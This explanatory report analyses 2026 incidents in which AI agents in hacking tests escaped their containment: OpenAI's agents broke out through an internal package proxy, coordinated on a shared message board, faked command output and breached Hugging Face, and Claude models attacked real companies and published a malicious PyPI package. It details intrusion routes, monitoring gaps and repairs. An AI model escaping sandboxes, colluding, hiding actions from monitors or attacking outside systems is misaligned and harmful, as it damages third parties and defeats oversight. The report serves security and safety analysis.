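In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of new models. The test environment had the kind of egress control that AISI's exercise had lacked, and the agents had no direct connection to the internet. Hundreds of them still reached it, starting from an internal server they used to install software, and then attacked Hugging Face.

The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. In it, OpenAI describes its own failure, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of the worst week. The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, examining the agents'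 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not check OpenAI's technical report.

### How a package proxy extends a sandbox's reach

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It set the network rules separately from the container. Some jobs could read web pages through a controlled cache, while others were supposed to have no internet access.

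Programming work often needs packages from the internet, so OpenAI ran a package proxy, an internal server that supplies software packages to machines without internet access. It used Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, on its own machines. When an agent requests a package, the proxy sends its stored copy. If it has none, it downloads the package from the public source, keeps a copy and passes it on, so the agent never contacts the source directly.

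This works only if the proxy can reach the internet, so the container's limits can't apply to it. The proxy's code then determines which addresses it fetches for an agent. If that code has a server-side request forgery flaw, an agent can use the proxy to reach other sites. A firewall that lets the proxy contact any site won't flag the request, because the proxy is allowed to make it.

A proxy also gives its users shared storage. Containers keep the agents' files and memory apart, but if one agent can save a file to the proxy, the others that use it can read that file. OpenAI made this easy by giving many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which allowed uploads. Under least privilege, each run would have had its own download-only credential.

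### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents first misused the proxy long before the attack on Hugging Face, and a different control failed at almost every step:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory | Least privilege, because the shared credential allowed uploads |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Egress control, because the proxy fetched addresses the agents chose |
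| 26 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | Authentication, because of a faulty signature check |
| 27 June | Searched the research network for open ports | Incident response, because staff saw the alert and let the run continue |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again after a rebuild | Egress control, because OpenAI had blocked known routes but kept the proxy |
| 9 July | Took over the virtual machine around their sandbox | Isolation of the sandbox |
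| 9 to 13 July | Used outside accounts and broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring, because nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 13 July | Became administrators of the rebuilt Artifactory | Safe handling of packages, because the proxy ran code hidden in one |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Updates and key storage, because of a published kernel flaw and a stolen key left in the cache |

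On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. This failed, but the attempt left a file in the proxy. (OpenAI's timeline lists an even earlier agent-written file, from 20 April.)

Four days later another agent lacked a protein database. It left a note in the proxy asking for the database, in case an agent elsewhere had it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the proxy became a message board. The shared credential let them write there, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

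By 26 May, agents were using a request forgery flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response, and the agents continued for another month.

The web cache had a similar weakness. It was supposed to provide controlled access to web content, but it also let agents change things on other people's websites. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job sent requests through the cache with Hugging Face tokens they had found on public pages. They created a repository on Hugging Face and then a small program there that relayed their requests to other sites. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was linked to the July attack.

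These early incidents probably made the later ones more likely. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for completing a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply as training went on. The model behind most of the July attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. A security flaw that staff had left unfixed could therefore affect the model's habits, and rebuilding the proxy would not remove those habits.

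### The June alert and the July restart

The June events happened during ExploitGym, a test in which each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret text called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability.

On 26 June agents found that Artifactory would accept an administrator token with an invalid signature and return a valid one. JFrog lists a high-severity flaw that matches this description, CVE-2026-65616. The agents created administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands inside the proxy.

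The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection had worked, and the responders had understood much of the activity. They may have been less alarmed because they expected hacking during a hacking test, but this activity was aimed at OpenAI's own network instead of the test's targets. OpenAI could have required any test that left its assigned machines to stop. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticizes the company's governance as well as its monitoring, and the June alert supports that criticism.

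OpenAI eventually had to act when the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found the unauthorized account and the plugins, took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt proxy running by early on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could ask the proxy to do.

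These repairs dealt with the flaws responders knew about. On 6 July the new proxy rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the incident response leaders still did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July with a model that had learned to look for such routes and the proxy still connected to both the agents and the internet.

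### The new route out

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt proxy to reach an open-source project's public bug tracker.

Later that day, agents set up new message boards. They could no longer use the shared credential to leave files, so they put messages in the names of folders they created in the proxy's cache. Removing the credential did not prevent this, apparently because the proxy accepted some requests without a login.

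On 9 July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine running its sandbox, and a second did the same independently that night. The second agent then tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. It got out instead by exploiting Artifactory, a server that those rules trusted.

Once outside, agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, which required no login, and used the application as a more convenient route to the internet. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Agents also stored material in a third party's account on a file-hosting service, using a publicly exposed password. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message board, and from 11 to 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

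OpenAI did not notice the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process ended the agents' runs, and nothing suggests that anyone did this to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

On the same day, agents also took over the rebuilt Artifactory. They gave it a software package that made it run their code while it read the package's contents. This is the same class of flaw as the unsafe pickles in inference servers. They then stole the key Artifactory uses to sign its tokens, which let them make valid administrator tokens.

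### Detection on 19 July

Six days later, agents running a different internal model found copies of the stolen key, along with code for using it, in parts of the proxy's cache that anyone could read. They used them to make themselves administrators without having to find a new flaw. OpenAI can't prevent this by deleting the sandbox after each run if agents can leave their tools on a server that isn't deleted.

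On 19 July, agents also escaped from Artifactory's container by adapting a published attack on the Linux kernel. They took over the host machine and then a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data.

A monitoring tool had raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 that day. By 14:43 the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They gained control of the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the most serious damage to OpenAI's systems happened during that time.

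Nobody yet knew of a connection with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, had asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts OpenAI's discovery a week after the breach.

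### Impossible tasks and a very large number of agents

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators think agents cannot exploit 30 to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. In one task, the program threw away the output the agent needed. An agent that could not succeed honestly had a reason to look for another way, and the proxy was one of the few things within its reach. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products do, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the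 board.

Impossible tasks don't fully explain the attack, since most of the agents never joined the main message board. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 on the board between 8 and 13 July. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

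The message board let agents do things that one agent probably could not have. When one found a credential or a flaw, hundreds of others could use it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A limit on how much each agent can do is therefore less effective if thousands run at once and share a server.

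The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not earned, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues support this with messages and reasoning from the transcripts, so their explanation is more convincing. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could apparently have got full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

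The figures for the scale of activity are fairly reliable, because Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board and traced a sample of its messages back to their senders. Their interpretation of the agents' motives is less certain. They had too much material to read themselves and left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

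### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. Responders disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also required every job in this environment to run in a microVM, and at first denied all outgoing connections. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the internal research model.

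The longer-term repairs cover the same three areas: isolation, network access and supporting services. OpenAI now requires untrusted or high-risk code to run in a virtual machine. This isolates code better than a container, but it would have done little to block the main route out of OpenAI's network, because the agents could send requests to the proxy from inside an intact sandbox. A microVM around an agent also would not have stopped the kernel attack on 19 July, because by then the agents were running commands in Artifactory's own container.

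The network changes are more relevant. OpenAI is adding two layers of network restrictions, one at each sandbox and one around the cluster, so an agent that gets past the first still has to get past the second. OpenAI also says that a compromised job or service should no longer be able to change its own network rules. On 19 July, agents had created new connection points in OpenAI's cloud that could have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

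Two layers can share a weakness if both trust the same proxy. OpenAI therefore says it is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk jobs can reach, and that these jobs are not allowed even indirect internet access. Some high-risk jobs can still use a service that holds cached internet content, which is safer than a proxy that fetches pages on request. OpenAI allows live fetching for other research jobs case by case, and each exception restores some of the old risk.

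Removing Artifactory does not help the other companies that use it, so JFrog had to repair the product. JFrog says in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but it doesn't specify the event. According to OpenAI, agents had been exploiting Artifactory since May, and they found new flaws after the July rebuild.

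JFrog published security advisories for 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with nine in the previous two and a half years. Six could make the server request addresses it shouldn't. Another, CVE-2026-66384, let agents replace a trusted container image in OpenAI's cache with their own, although OpenAI found no sign that any job ran the replacement. JFrog does not say how many of the flaws OpenAI's agents discovered. The last and most serious flaw, published on 28 August, could let someone without a login become an administrator under the default settings. A company that installed only the first round of fixes would have remained exposed to it.

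OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate job should touch. A tripwire can expose an intruder even if nobody knows which flaw the intruder used, and it should cause few false alarms. An agent that explores everything within reach, as the test agents did, seems quite likely to touch one. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search continuously for weaknesses.

OpenAI is building a tool to stop tests more quickly by halting all runs of a particular task or type of agent across the company. Staff on call are now also expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. In August OpenAI was still developing a system that would end a test if nobody responded to an alarm.

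The last group of repairs concerns the models' behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than 99% when OpenAI ran them with Codex's normal software and instructions. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort. But the ExploitGym instructions already told agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents spent days trying to get around that instruction. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it used in July, so it is hard to tell how different the two sets of instructions were.

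### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI's most important new monitors read an agent's tool calls along with its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In August the company estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave more detail in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It had replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

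OpenAI's own timeline makes it possible to check whether there was enough time. The breach could mean the moment when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data, at 04:38 on 11 July, or when an agent first ran a command there, at 16:07:

| Event | Hours before the first disclosure | Hours before the first command |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access after the rebuild, 8 July, 00:06 | 77 | 88 |
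| Agents run code in the application on Modal, 9 July, 08:30 | 44 | 56 |
| Agents first upload to the file-hosting account, 9 July, 18:59 | 34 | 45 |
| An agent posts the Hugging Face credentials, 10 July, 09:41 | 19 | 30 |

An alarm raised soon after the first outside access would have come about three days before the breach, so "more than a day" is plausible and even cautious. For the October figures, OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, because it is unlikely to have described a 76-hour lead as more than 30 hours. It may have used the escape on the night of 9 July, when the second agent got past the network rules.

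If so, the alarm might have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late for others, because the agents had already taken over the application on Modal by that morning. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". That claim is hard to reconcile with the timeline, unless OpenAI means only Hugging Face.

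The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident and then tested it on the same one. It shows that the monitors recognize a known attack, but not how well they would detect an unfamiliar one. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. It also says that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on these tests in July. Much of the improvement may therefore come from switching on such monitors where they were missing.

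The agents were easy to monitor in one respect, because they wrote openly about cheating, but they also tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made one command look like another or had faked its output, usually as a small test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both can be true only if the monitors use different records from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The transcripts still showed the agents preparing these tricks, so a monitor could have caught them at that stage. A model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

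An early alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, that correctly pointed to ExploitGym and the proxy. The new monitors would have shown responders the agents' reasoning as well as their network traffic, which might have made the danger clearer. But the rule that staff must pause a run unless they can show the alarm is false would probably have helped more in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. Staff who see it that way are likely to repair the server and restart the agents, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

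METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July, and OpenAI says it has since closed them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The training agent's escape through DNS queries in September is better evidence than the replay, because it was a real escape and used a route other than the package proxy. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response was far quicker than in July, although the figures are again OpenAI's own. The network repairs were still incomplete two months after the attack, because a wrong DNS setting had left a way out. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced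 models for 11 days to strengthen the containment, and resumed on 1 October.

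## How one processing job exposed Hugging Face's clusters

Hugging Face lets visitors preview uploaded datasets, so its servers have to open files from strangers. On 11 July 2026, agents that had left OpenAI's hacking tests through a package proxy uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers disclose its passwords. By that night, the agents had administrator rights on at least two of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters.

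The main source from the defender's side is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July. Hugging Face staff combined their own records with logs they recovered from the Modal application that the agents used as their outside base. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Much of the timeline is unflattering to Hugging Face, which makes it more credible. OpenAI's technical report describes the same events from the agents' side and matches the timeline on the main route, but differs on some times and counts.

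Some outside evidence also comes from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents kept tools and stolen data. The security company HiddenLayer found 544 files there and retrieved 510. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the files date from between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning. The last upload came within minutes of the sudden stop that Wijk and colleagues found among many of the agents.

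### Files that could read the server and run code

Hugging Face generates dataset previews with workers, programs that run in containers on its production Kubernetes cluster. A worker reads a dataset's configuration, opens the files listed there, and returns some rows for the website to display. The uploader writes the configuration and chooses the files. Some data formats can also refer to other files or contain expressions for the program reading them to evaluate, so an uploader can give instructions to a program inside the company's network.

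A preview service should therefore treat every file as hostile, even one from a known user. Anyone can open an account, and the agents were using other people's credentials, found in a public dataset. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in Hugging Face's public datasets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*) that systems for processing datasets get almost no security scrutiny because teams concentrate on the application itself.

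The first weakness involved HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file, which is useful when the data are very large. The agents' dataset named files on the worker's disk, and the worker opened them and returned their contents as rows of the dataset. This disclosed the worker's source code and environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password.

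The agents had first tried to make the worker fetch web addresses, including the cloud metadata service's. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) explains that a list of permitted addresses blocked those requests but did not apply to local files. Delinea sells credential-management software and has an interest in blaming credentials, but it takes these details from Hugging Face's timeline.

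The second weakness was in a function that finds pieces of a dataset inside larger files. A field meant for a number could contain a template, which the worker evaluated without restrictions. As with the unsafe templates in model files, this let the agents run their own code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both weaknesses as ways to execute code. The later timeline corrected this, because the first weakness only allowed an attacker to read files. That was enough to expose the first credentials, although security teams often treat file reading as less urgent than code execution. OpenAI describes another HDF5 flaw that made a worker return a small part of its memory.

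Under least privilege, the HDF5 weakness would have exposed only some source code and a short-lived token. A worker needs to read one dataset and return some rows, so its token could have covered that dataset alone. A separate program that never opened uploaded files could have held the database password.

### From the worker to the machine

Once the agents could run commands, they installed a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, the program downloaded new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, and it uploaded the results there. OpenAI counts 41 workers where its agents ran code.

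This channel would have been hard to block with ordinary egress control, because a preview worker has to contact Hugging Face to read datasets. A better rule would have let workers read from the site but not write to it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, where Hugging Face blocked direct outgoing traffic, the agents relayed it through a public web application hosted on Hugging Face.

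The worker's container could also reach the cloud metadata service, which supplied temporary credentials for the whole machine. At 17:33 the agents were using these credentials from outside addresses to list Hugging Face's networks and clusters, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). A program that previews datasets doesn't need the machine's credentials, so Hugging Face could have blocked containers from reaching this service. Requiring a session token, as Sysdig advises for flaws like LMDeploy's, would probably not have been enough alone, because code running in the container can request one.

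Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes accepts a machine's cloud credentials as proof of its identity. With that identity, the agents used Kubernetes' token service to get 24-hour tokens for the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers. These tokens were much more useful because the driver's role also let it create containers anywhere in the cluster, a permission it presumably did not need to attach disks.

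The agents then created a container with full privileges and access to the host's files. They had root on the host at 19:53 without exploiting a kernel flaw, because such a container is barely isolated from the host. They did the same on other machines, 11 in all, and their programs restarted if deleted. Kubernetes can refuse to start privileged containers, but Hugging Face had no rule requiring this. According to the security company SecureLayer7, such a rule would have blocked this step and forced the agents to continue with fewer privileges.

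*Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described this route from a container to the machine three years earlier. Hugging Face could have closed it by changing its settings, without waiting for a patch.

At 19:59 the agents logged in to the preview service's internal database with the password from the worker's environment. The password had no expiry date. Hugging Face found that the agents read from the database but changed nothing, and it found no bulk copying in its network records. If the database had accepted connections only from the workers' network and required a temporary password, anyone who had merely read a worker's settings would have been kept out.

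### From one cluster to the VPN, the other clusters and the source code

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agents read the cluster's secrets, including one that contained 136 keys. Two of those keys gave them access to the company's private network and to its other clusters. Anyone allowed to read one key in that secret could read all 136. Storing the keys in separate secrets, and letting each program read only its own, would have limited what the agents gained at this step.

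The first of the two keys was for Hugging Face's VPN, the private network connecting its machines over the internet. At 21:23 the agents used the key to add a machine they controlled to the network. The key was meant for automated software builds and was reusable, so the agents could enrol machines 181 times during the campaign, mostly from the sandbox on Modal. Some accounts mistake this figure for 181 Hugging Face devices. AuthMind, another security company, says the key's permissions exposed 22 machines, including some that connected to the source code. A single-use key that worked only from the build machines would have prevented these enrolments.

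The second key belonged to an internal connector, a service that gave staff and programs access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face used one connector credential for many clusters and had placed the connector's account in a built-in Kubernetes group that can do anything in a cluster. At 22:43 the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Delinea, other clusters had the same setup, and the agents reached most of them. A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the connector used, would have contained the damage.

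OpenAI reports a lower count, with administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. It says the agents also obtained a list of about 54 possible destinations through the connector. OpenAI describes the access to the first cluster as read-only, so the counts may differ partly because the two companies define administrative control differently. Hugging Face runs the clusters and can see the access to them, so its count of how many the agents reached is probably more reliable.

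OpenAI also says the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters. It dates the first command on a worker to 16:07 on 11 July. According to Hugging Face, the agents became administrators of two clusters only about six and a half hours later, so OpenAI's figure probably includes the time until they had also created privileged containers early the next morning. Delinea, however, places the first probes from inside the cluster at 10:10, before OpenAI's first known command. OpenAI and Hugging Face have not completely matched their records, but both put the spread within a single day.

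The secrets also included a key for signing identity tokens, like the one that agents later stole from OpenAI's Artifactory. Delinea says the agents were seen using tokens forged with this key only to read their own private datasets. But OpenAI's later report says an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte file from another user's account. Hugging Face could have kept the signing key in a separate service that signs approved requests without revealing the key.

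A stolen GitHub credential gave the agents access to Hugging Face's source code. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) lists the credential's permissions, which included changing code and opening pull requests. OpenAI says its agents downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they altered one, opened a draft pull request, and triggered an automated build that contacted an outside address.

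Hugging Face closed the request and deleted the branch, and no change reached its products. A credential that could only read the repositories it needed would have prevented the alteration. For credentials that need to write, a person could approve each outside or unusual change before the build system runs it. OpenAI also reports that the agents had used the VPN to get around the network limits that protected this code. If one key provides both the login and access to the permitted network, stealing that key can defeat both protections.

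Despite this reach, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, whose names suggested they contained solutions to ExploitGym and the related CyberGym test. The agents also read records of searches on the preview service. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions against judging the extent of the intrusion by the five datasets. Hugging Face also lost internal data and credentials, including some for its staff messaging system.

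### Requests that failed

The agents did not get everything they tried to reach:

| Attempt | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Make a worker fetch the cloud metadata address | The data loader accepted only listed web addresses |
| Change Hugging Face's cloud resources | The machine's cloud role did not permit it |
| Use the central credential store and the clusters' encryption keys, 84 operations | The agents' credentials lacked permission |
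| Connect to the main site's production database | It accepted only a private connection from listed addresses |
| Take over the software build system | Rules limited what the system would execute |
| List the wider cluster and read its secrets with one machine's credentials | Those credentials covered only that machine and its containers |

The first five come from Delinea's account and the last from OpenAI, which describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents got past the last restriction by obtaining tokens for the storage driver. The list of web addresses held only until the agents switched to local files. A control can therefore block every attempt on one route while the data remains reachable by another.

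The cloud role's refusals are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear because the agents sent their requests to change cloud resources as dry runs, which check whether an action is permitted without carrying it out. The refusals show that the role lacked the necessary rights, but the agents may not have intended to make the changes. The production database is a clearer defensive success. The agents tried to connect to it twice, and both attempts timed out because the agents had no network route to it.

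None of these controls required anyone to notice the attack, so they applied even on a Saturday night, when the response team had less cover than during office hours.

### What the figures count

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the incident, reports 17,613 recovered actions, which the company usually rounds to 17,600. Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The total excludes any actions investigators could not recover, and the company's accounts treat the many agents as one.

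Most of the actions failed or achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). Delinea calculates that only 271 of them, about 1.5%, belong to the three phases in which the agents moved into the internal network. An attacker who loses little with each failed attempt can keep looking for a combination of small mistakes, even if no single mistake is enough.

The recovered campaign ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. Dubach notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half of those days. Before that, they worked on the Modal sandbox and looked for a way in.

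noze's summary lists 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and another 7,677 on 11 July, the day they went from one worker to the other clusters. Hugging Face could not have stopped all 17,613 actions with better monitoring, because more than a quarter came before the break-in.

### An alert that did not reach the response team

Hugging Face's security software collects warnings, most of them harmless, from many sources. A language model sorts these warnings and looks for related ones. The company says it first found the intrusion this way. The events together pointed to an attacker, though none was conclusive alone.

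This is a sensible use for a language model. A fixed rule can flag a known malicious command, but a new login, an unusual database query and a token request may look normal on their own. A model can compare descriptions of these events and suggest a connection, while a person decides what to do. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false-alarm rate, so one detected intrusion does not show how reliable the system is.

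The system connected the warnings but "failed to correctly raise the alert’s criticality and trigger the on-call team", according to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Delinea. noze says the system failed to connect the signals, but Hugging Face's wording describes a failure after that step. The intrusion also took place mostly over a weekend, when fewer people were likely to be watching.

The agents' behaviour made the warnings harder to judge. A post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, examined the signs that distinguish such an attack from a human one. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, it found that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because they lost track of one another's work, and filled logs with meaningless text. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes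 for SANS, a security training organization, that many of the agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger an alarm.

According to OpenAI's timing, the agents read the 136-key object a little more than four hours after their first command on a worker. If the monitoring had flagged that command to someone within minutes, Hugging Face's team might have cut off the worker before the agents got the VPN and connector keys. The team would still have had to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff did not do when they received one in June. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after its staff identified the preview service as the way in.

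Language models also helped with the investigation. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked analysis of the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network.

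The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search found only about a quarter of the secrets in it. But the agents had left behind the keys they used, which let investigators decode the rest. Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would normally take days. The list of stolen credentials had to be complete, because any the company missed would have remained usable.

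### What Hugging Face repaired and rebuilt

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset software that had provided the way in. It addressed two important steps in the spread by blocking all its containers from the cloud metadata service and setting stricter rules on which containers its clusters may start. To reduce the delay in its response, it changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The evidence for these repairs is Hugging Face's own account.

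The company replaced the tokens and keys used by its infrastructure, even on clusters that the agents had not accessed. It moved more programs to workload identity, which gives a program temporary credentials after it proves what it is, so it doesn't need a permanent password. It also shut down the shared connector and began to rebuild it. The company said it would flag credentials that appear in unexpected places and restrict where credentials can be used. Such a restriction could have stopped the machine credentials from working at the outside hosting companies.

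Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt the compromised machines and, as a precaution, one core cluster. Lee says it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, because fragments of benchmark code looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding avoided the slow work of examining every suspicious file and the risk that one mistake would leave the agents' software in place. The new machines also needed new credentials, since a clean server would still have accepted a stolen key.

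## Claude models in test environments left open to the internet

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. OpenAI's agents had needed a zero-day to get out of their test environment, but Claude's test machines had an open internet connection by mistake.

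Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, in three incidents, led to break-ins. In each of the six, the model had to get a flag from a fictional company's machine. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access but didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, although the models still had their safety training.

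On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation.

### The four incidents

In one exercise, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its assigned target, looked elsewhere and found the real company's website. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognized that the company was real but carried on. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the test machine could reach it.

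Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the second incident. According to a document in its exercise, someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and many email providers required a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

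PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

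In the third incident, the test environment automatically shut down the target after 24 hours, while an unreleased research model was still attacking it. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement. It tested whether the internet was real, concluded that the internet was a replica, and assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's systems, but stopped after identifying the company as real and unrelated to the exercise.

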